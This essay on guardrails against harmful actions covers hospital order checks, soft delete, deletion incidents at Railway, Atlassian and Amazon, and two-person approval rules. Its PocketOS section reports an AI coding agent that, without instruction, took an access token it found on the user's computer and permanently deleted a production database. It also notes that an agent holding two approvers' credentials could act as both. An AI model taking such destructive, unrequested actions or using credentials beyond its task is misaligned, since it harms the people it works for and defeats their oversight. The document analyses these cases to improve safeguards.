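
The method counts near misses, meaning errors that clinicians noticed and corrected, rather than errors that reached a patient. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice by arguing that both kinds of error have the same causes and that near misses are up to 100 times more common, which makes large trials possible. But a check might mainly catch errors that clinicians would have noticed a minute later anyway, and so reduce near misses more than harm.

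From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. Another couldn't reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. The third had no check. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 40%.

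Unlike the laboratory experiments, this trial tested people over half a year of real work, against an error that occurred less than once in 1,000 orders. Re-entry missed more than half of the errors, but it worked on others even though clinicians had to do it in every session, so a typed confirmation can still help after it becomes routine.

Asking for the patient's details again probably works because it can expose a slip, and most wrong-patient orders seem to be slips made after an interruption. Spector and colleagues report that when researchers interviewed clinicians soon after a wrong-patient order, interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, and clicking on a neighbouring name in a list explained only 10.6%. In an interruption error, a doctor opens another patient's record to deal with the interruption, then returns to the original task and orders the drug in the record that is still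 open.

Later studies found similar effects with weaker designs. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports a test at five New York emergency departments of a dialog that clinicians couldn't close for 2.5 seconds. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, 2016) describes a Bronx hospital that asked for the patient's initials and year of birth and blocked the order after two wrong entries.

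| Check | Study | Design | Reduction in wrong-patient orders | Effort per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | Adelman and colleagues | randomised | 16% | one click |
| Click after a forced delay | Green and colleagues | before and after, with inpatients for comparison | 30%; 25% after two years | 4.2 seconds |
| Retype initials, gender and age | Adelman and colleagues | randomised | 40% | 6.6 seconds |
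| Retype initials and birth year | Lombardi | before and after | 35% | 6.2 seconds, 4.0 with practice |

The Bronx figure is the least reliable. It compares about six errors a week with four a week, over only eight weeks. The emergency department's share of the hospital system's errors fell from 37% to 19%, which implies that errors elsewhere rose by more than half. The weekly counts therefore evidently varied a lot for other reasons.

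The forced delay did better than laboratory results would have suggested. In the laboratory, a longer delay put people off harmless and dangerous requests about equally. In the hospital dialog, the delay gave clinicians time to read the one fact that could reveal the error. Most of the reduction was still there two years later. Some of the benefit of re-entry may also come from slowing people down rather than from the typing.

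Clinicians at the Bronx hospital said they often noticed they had the wrong patient as soon as the prompt appeared, before typing anything. But Lombardi also notes that the prompt covered only about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it, so a hurried doctor could copy them without thinking about who the patient was. During testing, the prompt sometimes failed to appear, and it locked some clinicians out of ordering anything for a patient for the entire stay.

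### A few seconds, many times

Each of these checks takes little time, but together they take a lot. Green and colleagues calculated that physicians spent an hour and a half looking at the dialog for each wrong-patient order that the delay prevented. NEJM Journal Watch reported that the delay added an average of 2.1 minutes to a physician's shift. Applying the 2009 error rate to Adelman's trial gives roughly two hours of re-entry per prevented order. Robert Wears raised the objection in the title of his article, "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year," which appeared in the same issue as Green and colleagues' paper.

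Two hours is well spent preventing an error that would have killed someone, but excessive for one the doctor would have corrected within ten minutes. The measure counts only errors that clinicians did correct, so the studies can't show how often each was the case.

Official advice has moved away from re-entry. *Patient Identification* (2016), from the US government office for health information technology (ONC), suggested that clinicians re-enter the patient's initials before signing an order. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025) instead recommends displaying the patient's photograph throughout the record. It keeps re-entry as one alternative where photographs are unavailable, and as an option for newborn units, where twins and other siblings are easy to confuse.

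A photograph gives clinicians the same chance to notice a mismatch without interrupting them. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2,558,746 orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed a photograph, with no added time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of such an error at a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients without one may differ in other ways, such as having arrived in an emergency. The evidence for re-entry is stronger, but photographs take no extra time, which probably matters more for whether a guardrail lasts.

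ONC completely dropped another of its 2016 recommendations, which advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. The limit seemed sensible because interruptions often cause errors, but a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders then found no reduction in wrong-patient orders compared with allowing four open records. Clinicians allowed four mostly had only one open when they ordered, so the trial may have missed a benefit. However, *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians under such limits borrowed colleagues' log-ins and gave orders verbally, so a restriction that hinders necessary work can lead people to do something less safe than what it forbids.

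### Which dangers deserve a hard stop

Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm, so that software interrupts doctors for serious dangers and leaves minor ones in the background. The Alabama figures indirectly support this. When warnings about fatal reactions appear in the same box as thousands of warnings about itching, doctors override both at nearly the same rate.

Accuracy can matter as much as severity. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about newer blood thinners, which appeared only for errors on which experts clearly agreed. Prescribers changed the order after 34.2% of the alerts, far more often than in Alabama. The trial involved different drugs and only 243 patient encounters, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

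Severity alone doesn't justify a hard stop. Strom's team blocked one of the best-established dangerous drug combinations. The block stopped fewer than 4% of prescriptions but still delayed urgent treatment. A hard stop suits a danger that is both severe and almost never worth accepting. If a severe danger has legitimate exceptions, the software needs a quick way to identify them, such as checking whether the patient has a condition that calls for both drugs.

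### From prescriptions to deletions

Blocking a deletion is usually safer than blocking a prescription, because an unwanted database can normally stay on disk for another day, while a patient's infection gets worse as the doctor waits for the pharmacy. Hard stops should therefore be acceptable for a wider range of deletions than of drug orders, even at the same rate of false alarms.

An outage removes much of this advantage. If a full disk has stopped a company's main database, an engineer may have to delete files immediately, and waiting for permission prolongs the outage. A hard stop on such a system needs an emergency override that works at any hour. Otherwise engineers will find their own workarounds, as clinicians did when they borrowed log-ins.

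The re-entry trial's findings should apply well to administrators who work on several similar machines. An engineer with one window open on a test database and another on the live one can return from an interruption to the wrong window, just as a doctor can return to the wrong record. Typing the database's name before deleting the database would expose that error, provided the engineer types it from memory. A prompt that displays the name to copy has the same weakness as the Bronx hospital's visible header.

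Asking for the name again works less well when someone is approving an AI agent's commands. The doctor has a patient in mind and can compare that patient with the screen. An operator who asked an agent to free up some space may have no particular database in mind, and so would be retyping the name the agent chose with nothing to check it against.

Adelman's way of counting errors could be as useful to software companies as the guardrail he tested. A company that uses soft delete could count how often someone deletes an item, restores it within ten minutes and then deletes a different one. This would measure mistaken deletions in ordinary work, without staged hazards or real losses, and the company could test a new prompt on thousands of near misses.

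## Incident reports: deletions that could be undone and deletions that could not

With soft delete, a program marks an item as deleted, hides it, waits for a set period and then destroys the data. Marking can be as simple as changing one value in a database so that ordinary searches skip the item. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes how this works for files that companies store in Google's data centres. A deleted file disappears from normal listings and programs can no longer read it, but for seven days the customer can list deleted files and restore any of them as a new live copy. Google then destroys the file. Customers can choose a period of up to 90 days, but nobody can shorten the wait for a file once it has started.

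The idea of a trash folder comes from desktop computers. Apple's Lisa had a wastebasket in 1983 and the Macintosh had a trash can in 1984. The early Macintosh trash lost its contents when the computer restarted, but from 1991 it kept everything until the user emptied it. Microsoft added the Recycle Bin to Windows in 1995. Some later versions, such as Android's, permanently delete items after 30 days, so users don't have to remember to empty them.

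These bins cover only some deletions. Windows moves a file to the Recycle Bin when someone deletes it in File Explorer, the program that shows folders and icons, but deletes it permanently when someone uses the command prompt. The Linux command rm doesn't use the trash either. A single command can therefore delete a thousand folders without leaving a copy in the bin to restore.

### The case for undo

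Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, made the case for undo in his book *The Humane Interface*. According to Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), he argued that habit makes confirmation boxes useless against errors, while the boxes still slow people down when they have made no mistake. *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, a set of Brown University course notes, adds that a prompt that changed every time might prevent the habit but would annoy people and distract them from their work.

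Salon's writer had recently lost the minutes of a board meeting this way. An hour into the meeting, a colleague asked the writer to send the minutes wirelessly from a Palm organiser. The writer chose "Delete Memo" instead of "Beam Memo", misread the confirmation box as a question about beaming, and pressed OK. The Palm could undo edits to a memo's text but not the deletion of a memo.

Raskin's son Aza made the same argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart. His model was Gmail, which deletes a message at once, shows an undo link, and keeps the message in the trash. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, admired a similar link for discarded replies. Gmail's Discard button was right next to Save, so people were bound to hit it by accident.

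Platt argued in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that fixing the few errors takes less time than asking about every action. Suppose someone deletes 200 files, one of them wrongly. At two seconds each, confirmation prompts take nearly seven minutes, even if the person catches the error. With undo, the 199 correct deletions take no extra time, and reversing the wrong one takes perhaps half a minute. Undo also helps someone who learns the next morning that the deleted file was the only copy.

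Confirmation prompts are more effective than Platt and Aza Raskin claimed. Platt called them "completely ineffective", and Raskin thought that even typing an item's name was little better than an ordinary warning, because people concentrate on the typing instead of the decision. Neither offered an experiment. A later hospital trial by Adelman and colleagues showed that a confirming click and retyping both prevent some errors. But more than half of the errors still occurred with retyping, so undo is still the better protection for anything that software can restore.

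Undo is harder to build than a prompt because, as Salon points out, the program has to store every change to the user's data. Shared documents make it harder still. One of A List Apart's readers asked what undo should do when someone else has already typed where the deleted text used to be. Soft delete avoids much of this difficulty because it restores a whole item, such as a file or a database, instead of reversing one change in a long series.

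### One call to Railway

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the startup's production database, the live one its customers relied on. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

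Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deleting a database as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to. It found an access token, which a program presents in place of a password, on the user's computer. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume (a virtual disk) that held the database.

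The request went to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service. The API checked the token and immediately deleted the volume, with no way to undo it. Someone deleting the same volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, would have had 48 hours to restore it. The API offered no such period because customers' automated scripts relied on it to carry out any authorised command at once.

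The token made the damage possible because it gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens that worked for only one project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. If the token had covered only a test project, the agent couldn't have touched the live database.

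PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the call had deleted the backups too. Railway said that the deletion only made them look unavailable on the dashboard, and that the company also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's relieved message of 27 April. Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window as dashboard deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

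Railway's staff had known about the gap. On 13 April a customer found two volumes attached to the same database, which stopped it from starting. The customer tried to fix this with `volumeDelete` but deleted the volume that held the company's live data, then asked on Railway's support forum for any copy from before the deletion (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applied only to the dashboard and that the API's documentation warned of permanent deletion. The thread records no recovery, and the forum later marked it as solved because nobody had posted again.

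Railway's *Changelog #0288*, which announced the new window, blames the speed of agents and says that a human "hesitates before a bad command". But the customer in the support thread was a person who made the same call and suffered a similar loss. Agents may well find such gaps more often, since they work through APIs and command lines all day, but this gap was just as dangerous for anyone who wrote a script.

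The 48-hour window had been working as designed, but it covered only deletions made through the dashboard, which people use, and not those made through the route that machines use. Similarly, rm's safeguard against deleting `/` didn't apply to systemd, which had its own deletion code. Soft delete is safest in the storage system itself, where it covers every route. Google's version works this way, keeping a file whether a person deleted it on the website, a program deleted it through the API, a newer file replaced it or an automatic rule expired it.

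Railway made the change within days, although scripts had depended on the old behaviour. Most of those scripts probably still work, because a deleted volume still disappears from view immediately. But 48 hours is short enough that if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday morning, the data is gone.

### Atlassian and Amazon

Atlassian, which sells software that companies use to track their work, said in its public review of an outage that a script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022). Engineers had meant to remove an old add-on called Insight from those sites, but the team that asked for the deletion gave the team that ran it the ID numbers of the sites instead of the add-ons. The API accepted either kind of ID and deleted whatever it referred to, without indicating whether that was a site or an add-on.

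Several checks failed to catch the error. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which command it called but not the list of IDs. A test on a practice system couldn't expose the error because the IDs didn't exist there. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 real sites, and it correctly removed only the add-on. But the IDs for those 30 sites came from before the misunderstanding, so the trial run didn't test the list that did the damage.

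Atlassian already had a form of soft delete. According to a statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, which the company sometimes needed to do "for compliance reasons". The engineers ran it in the permanent mode.

Backups preserved the data, and Atlassian reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of work, but restoring it took up to 14 days. Each backup mixed many customers' data, so engineers had to extract each site's share. At first they created a new site to replace each deleted one. The new sites had new IDs, so engineers had to update references to the old IDs throughout the system. The process took about 70 steps, and Atlassian estimated that restoring everyone this way would take three weeks. Halfway through, the engineers switched to reusing the old IDs, which removed more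 than half of the steps. Soft delete would have left the sites and their IDs in place, so restoring them would mostly have meant making them visible again.

The script had also deleted customers' contact details and the web addresses they needed to file a support request, so many of those affected couldn't report the problem, and Atlassian couldn't easily reach them.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It then required that customer data be soft-deleted before anyone could destroy it, and that any such deletion start with Atlassian's own sites and have a tested way to undo it. By August, it had cut the number of internal services that could delete sites. In November, it announced that it would suspend each site for 14 days before deleting it and show a notice to the site's administrators.

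The Amazon case involved the removal of servers rather than data. Amazon's S3 stores files for many websites and apps. On 28 February 2017, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers from service. The engineer entered one input incorrectly and removed many more than intended. Some of the removed servers supported the index, which records where every file is, and the system that allocates space for new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to recover.

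Soft delete wouldn't have helped much, because Amazon could put the servers back but couldn't avoid the long restart. Amazon instead changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave part of the system with fewer servers than it needs. This check covers more cases than rm's protection against deleting `/`, because it depends on what the command would do rather than on what the engineer typed.

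A limit on speed would have helped Atlassian too. Its script deleted sites one after another, at about 38 a minute. The first customer complained after eight minutes, when the script had probably deleted about 300 sites. It had finished by the time Atlassian declared an incident, 39 minutes after the start. At one site a minute, the script would have deleted about 8 sites before the first complaint and 39 before Atlassian declared an incident. The whole job would have taken about 15 hours, which would have been acceptable for cleaning up an old add-on.

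Limits on speed and size work only when the damage is spread over many items. PocketOS lost one volume, and no reasonable limit would have stopped a customer from deleting just one.

| Incident | Missing guardrail | Time to recover | What the operator added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | a limit on how many servers one command could remove | over 4 hours | slower removal and a minimum for each part of the system |
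| Atlassian, 2022 | compulsory soft delete, and a check on what each ID referred to | up to 14 days | soft delete before any destruction, deletion in stages, fewer services able to delete |
| PocketOS, 2026 | a recovery window on the API | 30-hour outage | 48 hours to undo, for backups as well |

None of the three operators listed a new confirmation prompt among its fixes. Atlassian had the best reason to add one, since it named the lack of a warning as one of two causes. Its engineers didn't know the script was about to delete 883 entire sites, and a prompt would have shown them. But someone would still have had to read it, and scripts often run with nobody watching.

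### Accidents that nobody writes up

Companies publish reports about outages that their customers noticed but rarely about near misses that a guardrail caught, so a collection of incident reports makes guardrails look less effective than they are. Atlassian mentions that it regularly restores data for customers who have deleted it by accident. Nobody writes a public review of those cases, although each deletion could have been catastrophic. The 290 reports of agents damaging people's files have the same bias.

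The reports are also poor evidence that the fixes work. AWS predicted that its changes would prevent a similar event, but if the new minimum has since stopped an engineer from removing too many servers, there was no outage and so no report.

Operators also have a reputation to protect and sometimes something to sell. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own tools for agents and claims that their fixed list of commands makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, although an agent can still misuse a command on the list. The reports are most reliable on technical details, such as what a command did and why nothing stopped it, because affected customers could often contradict a false account.

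### Soft delete by default

In March 2024, Google turned on soft delete for all existing and new buckets, the containers in which its customers store files. Google Cloud says it did this because accidental and malicious deletion were customers' top worries about their data. Noer and Roth (2024) add in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* that companies may clean up old data faster when they know they can undo a mistake.

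Google restores about 10 million files an hour, so restoring a billion files takes around four days. To finish before the seven-day deadline, a company must notice the loss within about three days. Google advises a longer recovery period for very large buckets.

Someone with enough access can also get around the protection. When a Google Cloud customer changes the waiting period, the change applies only to later deletions. Files already waiting stay protected, but someone could set the period to zero and then delete other files permanently. Deleting the Google Cloud project that contains a bucket also makes the bucket's files impossible to restore through soft delete. An agent with an administrator's token could do either, so soft delete doesn't remove the need for tokens with narrow permissions.

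Microsoft went further with Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. A company that loses a key can't read the data it encrypted with it, and a key takes up hardly any space to keep. Microsoft keeps deleted keys for 90 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period of at least seven, and nobody can turn this retention off. To destroy a key sooner, a user has to delete it and then purge it, which takes a separate permission. A company can therefore let many employees delete keys but only one or two destroy them.

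A stricter setting, purge protection, is off by default. Microsoft says that when it is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can purge a deleted key before the retention period ends. This is the only guardrail in these cases that has no override. That is tolerable because waiting does little harm compared with losing a key, which may be enormously damaging.

Microsoft took much longer than planned to make soft delete compulsory in Azure Key Vault. *Breaking Change* (Kolica, 2020) announced in August 2020 that it would apply to every vault by the end of that year, to protect customers from accidental or malicious deletion. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* later gave the date as February 2025, and Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'* confirms that the change happened then. Kolica had warned that the change could break customers' scripts, which was probably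 at least part of the reason for the delay.

### Why people switch it off

Those scripts would break because nobody can reuse a deleted vault's name in the same location while the vault can still be recovered. Some scripts delete a key and immediately create a new one under the old name, and with soft delete on, the second step fails. The obvious fix is to make the script purge the deleted key before creating the new one, but that removes the protection and requires the company to give the script permission to destroy keys.

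Google made the opposite choice for buckets. A customer can reuse a deleted bucket's name, but then can't restore the old bucket until they remove the new one. This makes it easier for scripts to reuse names, but makes recovery from an accidental deletion less convenient.

Storage is the other common cost, because customers pay for deleted files until Google destroys them. The extra cost is

waiting period × amount deleted × price.

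Noer and Roth give the example of a company that stores a million gigabytes and deletes 100,000 of them each month. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, seven days of soft delete costs about $460, which adds 2.3% to the storage bill. But a temporary file deleted after one hour costs 169 times as much to store as it would without soft delete, because the customer pays for another 168 hours. Google advises customers to turn the feature off for temporary files.

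Instaclustr (2024), which runs databases for other companies, turned off Google's soft delete on 28 August 2024, a few days before Google began charging for it. It already kept its own backups for seven days and didn't want customers to pay twice for the same protection. The decision was about cost and left other protection in place, unlike a developer's decision to silence an agent's prompts in the middle of a task. Soft delete doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so objections to it are most likely to come from people who review the bills.

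Deleted files also keep taking up space until the system permanently removes them, so an engineer trying to free up a full disk has a good reason to bypass the wait. Windows lets people do this by holding down the Shift key while deleting a file. The shortcut can become a habit, like the `-f` in `rm -rf`.

The law sometimes requires companies to destroy data. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in many circumstances. A wait of a few days may be acceptable, but the company still needs a way to delete data permanently. Atlassian used the same script for recoverable and permanent deletion, so someone who chose the wrong mode could permanently delete data they meant to keep recoverable. A separate tool with its own permission, like Azure's purge, makes that error much harder.

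### What a waiting period can't reverse

Soft delete lets people recover data, but they still go without it until it is restored. PocketOS got everything back but still had a 30-hour outage. Some settings may also be lost. When a customer recovers an Azure vault, Microsoft doesn't restore the settings that recorded who could use it, so the customer has to create them again.

The outage at least reveals the error. Hiding a busy database causes complaints within minutes, long before the system destroys anything. But if an agent deletes tax records that an accountant opens once a year, even a 90-day waiting period will probably end before anyone notices. The less often people use data, the longer its waiting period should be.

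Many harmful actions aren't deletions, and some of these can't be undone either. The sender of an email can't take it back once it has reached someone else's computer. Matuschak's *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* explains that Gmail's option to undo sending works by holding the message for several seconds before it goes out. A bank could hold a payment in the same way, but after the money has arrived, getting it back may depend on the recipient. If an agent posts a password on a public website, deleting the page doesn't remove the copies other people have made. The owner can replace a leaked password, but can't replace a customer's leaked medical history.

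When someone sends a message or payment, the delay has to come before the action takes effect, so the sender has to wait. Soft delete mostly avoids this problem because the file disappears immediately. One of A List Apart's readers predicted that any delay would annoy people who use email for urgent business. A few seconds is enough to catch a slip that the sender notices at once, but it does little for someone who believes the message is right, as the employee who sent Hawaii's missile alert did.

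## Records of rules that require two people

A delay only gives the same person longer to think, whereas a two-person rule brings in somebody else.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

Just after 8 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a night-shift employee at Hawaii's emergency agency started a drill by phoning the warning centre with a simulated report of a missile attack. The message began and ended with "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE", according to the state's investigator (Oliveira, 2018, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*). But the recording also included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", which came from the script for a real attack, according to the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) testimony to a Senate committee (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

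One employee said he heard only the second phrase. His software's menu offered a test alert, which went to the agency's staff, and a real alert, which went to the public. He chose the real one and clicked yes when the software asked him to confirm. A minute later, the warning reached his colleagues' phones.

The FCC's conclusion that he made a mistake, rather than a slip, depends largely on his own account. He told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he was "100 percent sure" the threat was real. His behaviour afterwards fits that account. When a colleague told him to cancel the alert, he sat without responding until someone else took his mouse and cancelled it. Someone who had picked the wrong menu item by accident would probably have hurried to correct it.

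Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action, as in "Are you sure you want to send a Real World Ballistic Missile Alert?", and that the software require a supervisor's password. Naming the action alone wouldn't have stopped someone who meant to send that alert. McGinnis argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped it, because nobody else on duty thought the attack was real.

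That is likely but not certain. A second officer who knew about the drill would have expected to approve a test alert. The centre had already practised the checklist 26 times, and an officer who had approved 26 test alerts might well approve the next request without noticing that it was for a real one. The agency's new rule requires two people to sign off on tests as well as live alerts (Fowlkes, 2018, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*), so officers have many chances to form this habit. Oliveira's wording for the prompt, "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert", would therefore help the second officer, who expects a test, more than the sender, who already believes the alert is real.

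A rule that only a supervisor could approve the public alert might have delayed the warning in a real attack, when staff would have had to send it within the first five minutes. The day shift's supervisor wasn't in the centre during the drill because he thought the night shift was running it. The FCC instead recommended requiring more than one qualified person, so any two trained officers on the shift could meet the requirement.

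The public waited 38 minutes for an official correction, partly because the agency wrongly believed that it had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first. An official called FEMA at 8:26, couldn't get through, and reached someone at 8:30. The correction went out at 8:45. Requiring a second person's approval is useful before a harmful action, but anyone on duty should be able to stop or correct the action alone.

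### From nuclear weapons to server rooms

The US military has long used two-person rules for nuclear weapons. A 1996 Department of Defense manual requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) states that the purpose is to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect or unauthorised act on a weapon or its critical parts.

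The U.S. Air Force instruction requires both people to have passed a reliability screening programme and completed safety training. Each must also know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A guard who watches a technician connect a cable but can't tell whether it's the right cable doesn't count as a second person. By the same standard, a salesperson who clicks "approve" on an engineer's request to delete a database wouldn't count either.

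Another Department of Defense document bars people with Sigma 14 clearance from two-person teams that could give them access to a weapon. This clearance covers ways of defeating the controls that prevent unauthorised use. The restriction is meant to stop one corrupt team member from supplying both that knowledge and physical access.

The military later applied the idea to secret information. Schneier recalls in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the US Navy introduced two-person control of encryption keys after one of its officers, John Walker, sold keys to the Soviet Union. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked a large number of the agency's secret documents. The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators at the time, according to The Washington Times (2013). Its director, Keith Alexander, announced "a two-man rule" on television, as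 Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reports. An administrator would need a second one present to access or move important data, and entering a server room would take two people. Alexander warned that the change would take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Two people might have to enter a room together, but either could then reach equipment that should have been locked.

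The NSA told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of its 40 security reforms were complete. The auditors examined seven of the 40 and found that the agency had reported some as complete when they were only partly done. Officials sometimes wrote the supporting internal reports after declaring a reform finished. An NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and considered its progress "a good news story".

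The audit shows how far an announced rule can differ from the one in force. Its public version is heavily redacted and gives no count of thefts or errors that a second person stopped, so it can't show how effective the rule was.

### How software enforces the rule

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, applies a two-person rule to companies' backups. An attacker or careless administrator with full control of the backups could shorten the period for recovering deleted ones and then destroy them. To prevent this, a company links its backups to a separate object called a Resource Guard, which a different person controls. The procedure, as Microsoft (2022) and its later documentation describe it, goes as follows:

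1. A security administrator creates the Resource Guard. The backup administrator must not have Contributor rights on it, according to Microsoft's *Create a Resource Guard and enable Multi-user authorization in Azure Backup*.
2. To carry out a protected operation, the backup administrator asks for those rights.
3. The security administrator decides whether to grant them.
4. The backup administrator issues the command. Azure checks for rights on both the backups and the Resource Guard, and the command fails if either is missing.
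5. The security administrator makes sure that the rights end once the work is done or after a set time. Microsoft suggests a tool that can do this automatically.

The fifth step is essential because the approval covers a set of rights rather than one command. Until those rights end, the backup administrator can use them for other protected operations. Someone who asked to shorten a recovery period could also stop a backup and delete its data, which the security administrator never considered. The approval has the same weakness as a broad allow rule for an AI agent, except that it expires.

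Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a rule for companies that have lost control of their main account and need their backups. The company asks to open an isolated backup vault from a clean account, and a team of trusted people has to agree. AWS's *Amazon Backup adds new Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* explains that the request identifies the vault and can include a comment, so the approvers know which vault they are opening. This is more specific than a request for rights. AWS also advises customers to manage the team in a separate AWS organization, so that an attacker who takes over the main one can't replace the team's members.

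Both systems make it hard for one person to switch off the rule. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* says that removing the protection is itself a protected operation, because a single administrator could otherwise remove it immediately. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* says that an administrator's request to change or delete the approval team takes effect only if the team approves. By contrast, a developer can turn off an agent's prompts without anyone else's approval.

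Software can check only that two accounts agreed. An engineer who knows a colleague's password, or an AI agent that finds both people's credentials on the same computer, can act as both people. In May 2026, AWS began requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code from an email when they vote (AWS, 2026). This makes a stolen password less useful, but an approver can still enter the code without reading the request.

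### Emergencies

A two-person rule can fail because one of the people is asleep. The Air Force instruction allows people to break its two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but it doesn't count war plan exercises as emergencies. Otherwise, units might get used to breaking the rule whenever they practised working fast.

Software companies often provide an emergency override known as "breakglass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book from Google, recommends limiting the override to the few people responsible for keeping a service running, closely monitoring every use and testing it regularly. A log of the person, the command and the reason lets a colleague review the decision afterwards. That discourages abuse but can't bring back a deleted database, so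 an override for permanent deletion should be more restricted than one for restarting a server. If engineers use the override every week, it has replaced the two-person rule as the ordinary procedure.

Companies can reduce the need for overrides by naming more approvers than they require. Suppose each approver has a 70% chance of answering at night. A request that needs approval from both members of a two-person team will succeed 49% of the time, while one that needs approval from any two members of a five-person team will succeed about 97% of the time.

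A larger team can also be less safe. Suppose each of the five independently approves a bad request 20% of the time, and all five vote. The chance that at least two approve is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%.

That is worse than the 20% chance with a single approver, and far worse than the 4% chance when two named approvers must both agree. The three members who saw the problem can't stop the request unless their refusals count. A company can fix this by letting any refusal halt the request until somebody resolves the objection.

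### The value of independence

The 4% figure assumes that the two people's errors are independent. If each misses 20% of errors, the second will miss a fifth of what the first missed, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. But the second person may simply trust the first. If this happens in a share t of cases, and they check properly in the rest, the share of errors that both miss is

0.2 × [t + (1 − t) × 0.2].

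| Second person's behaviour | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|
| always checks independently | 4% |
| trusts the first person half the time | 12% |
| trusts the first person nine times in ten | 18.4% |
| always trusts the first person | 20% |

A second person who usually trusts the first therefore adds almost nothing, although the record shows two approvals every time.

Two people can also miss the same errors without trusting or even talking to each other. Imagine that half of all errors are easy to spot and half are hard. Each person misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, which averages 20%. Together they miss 0.04% of the easy errors and about 14.4% of the hard ones, or 7.2% overall, instead of the 4% they would miss if their misses were independent. A deletion hidden inside an innocent-looking script is hard for anyone to spot. Two engineers with the same training will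 probably both miss it, while someone who knows what data the script touches might not.

Adding a second check can make the first one worse. If both people check less carefully because they expect the other to catch any problem, and each then misses 45% of errors, about 20% will get past both. One careful person could have provided the same protection.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

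Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers have watched these checks closely enough to see whether the second nurse works independently, for example by calculating the dose alone before comparing answers. In a primed check, the first nurse suggests the answer by saying something like, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent double check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for about 92%, and no complete double check for the rest.

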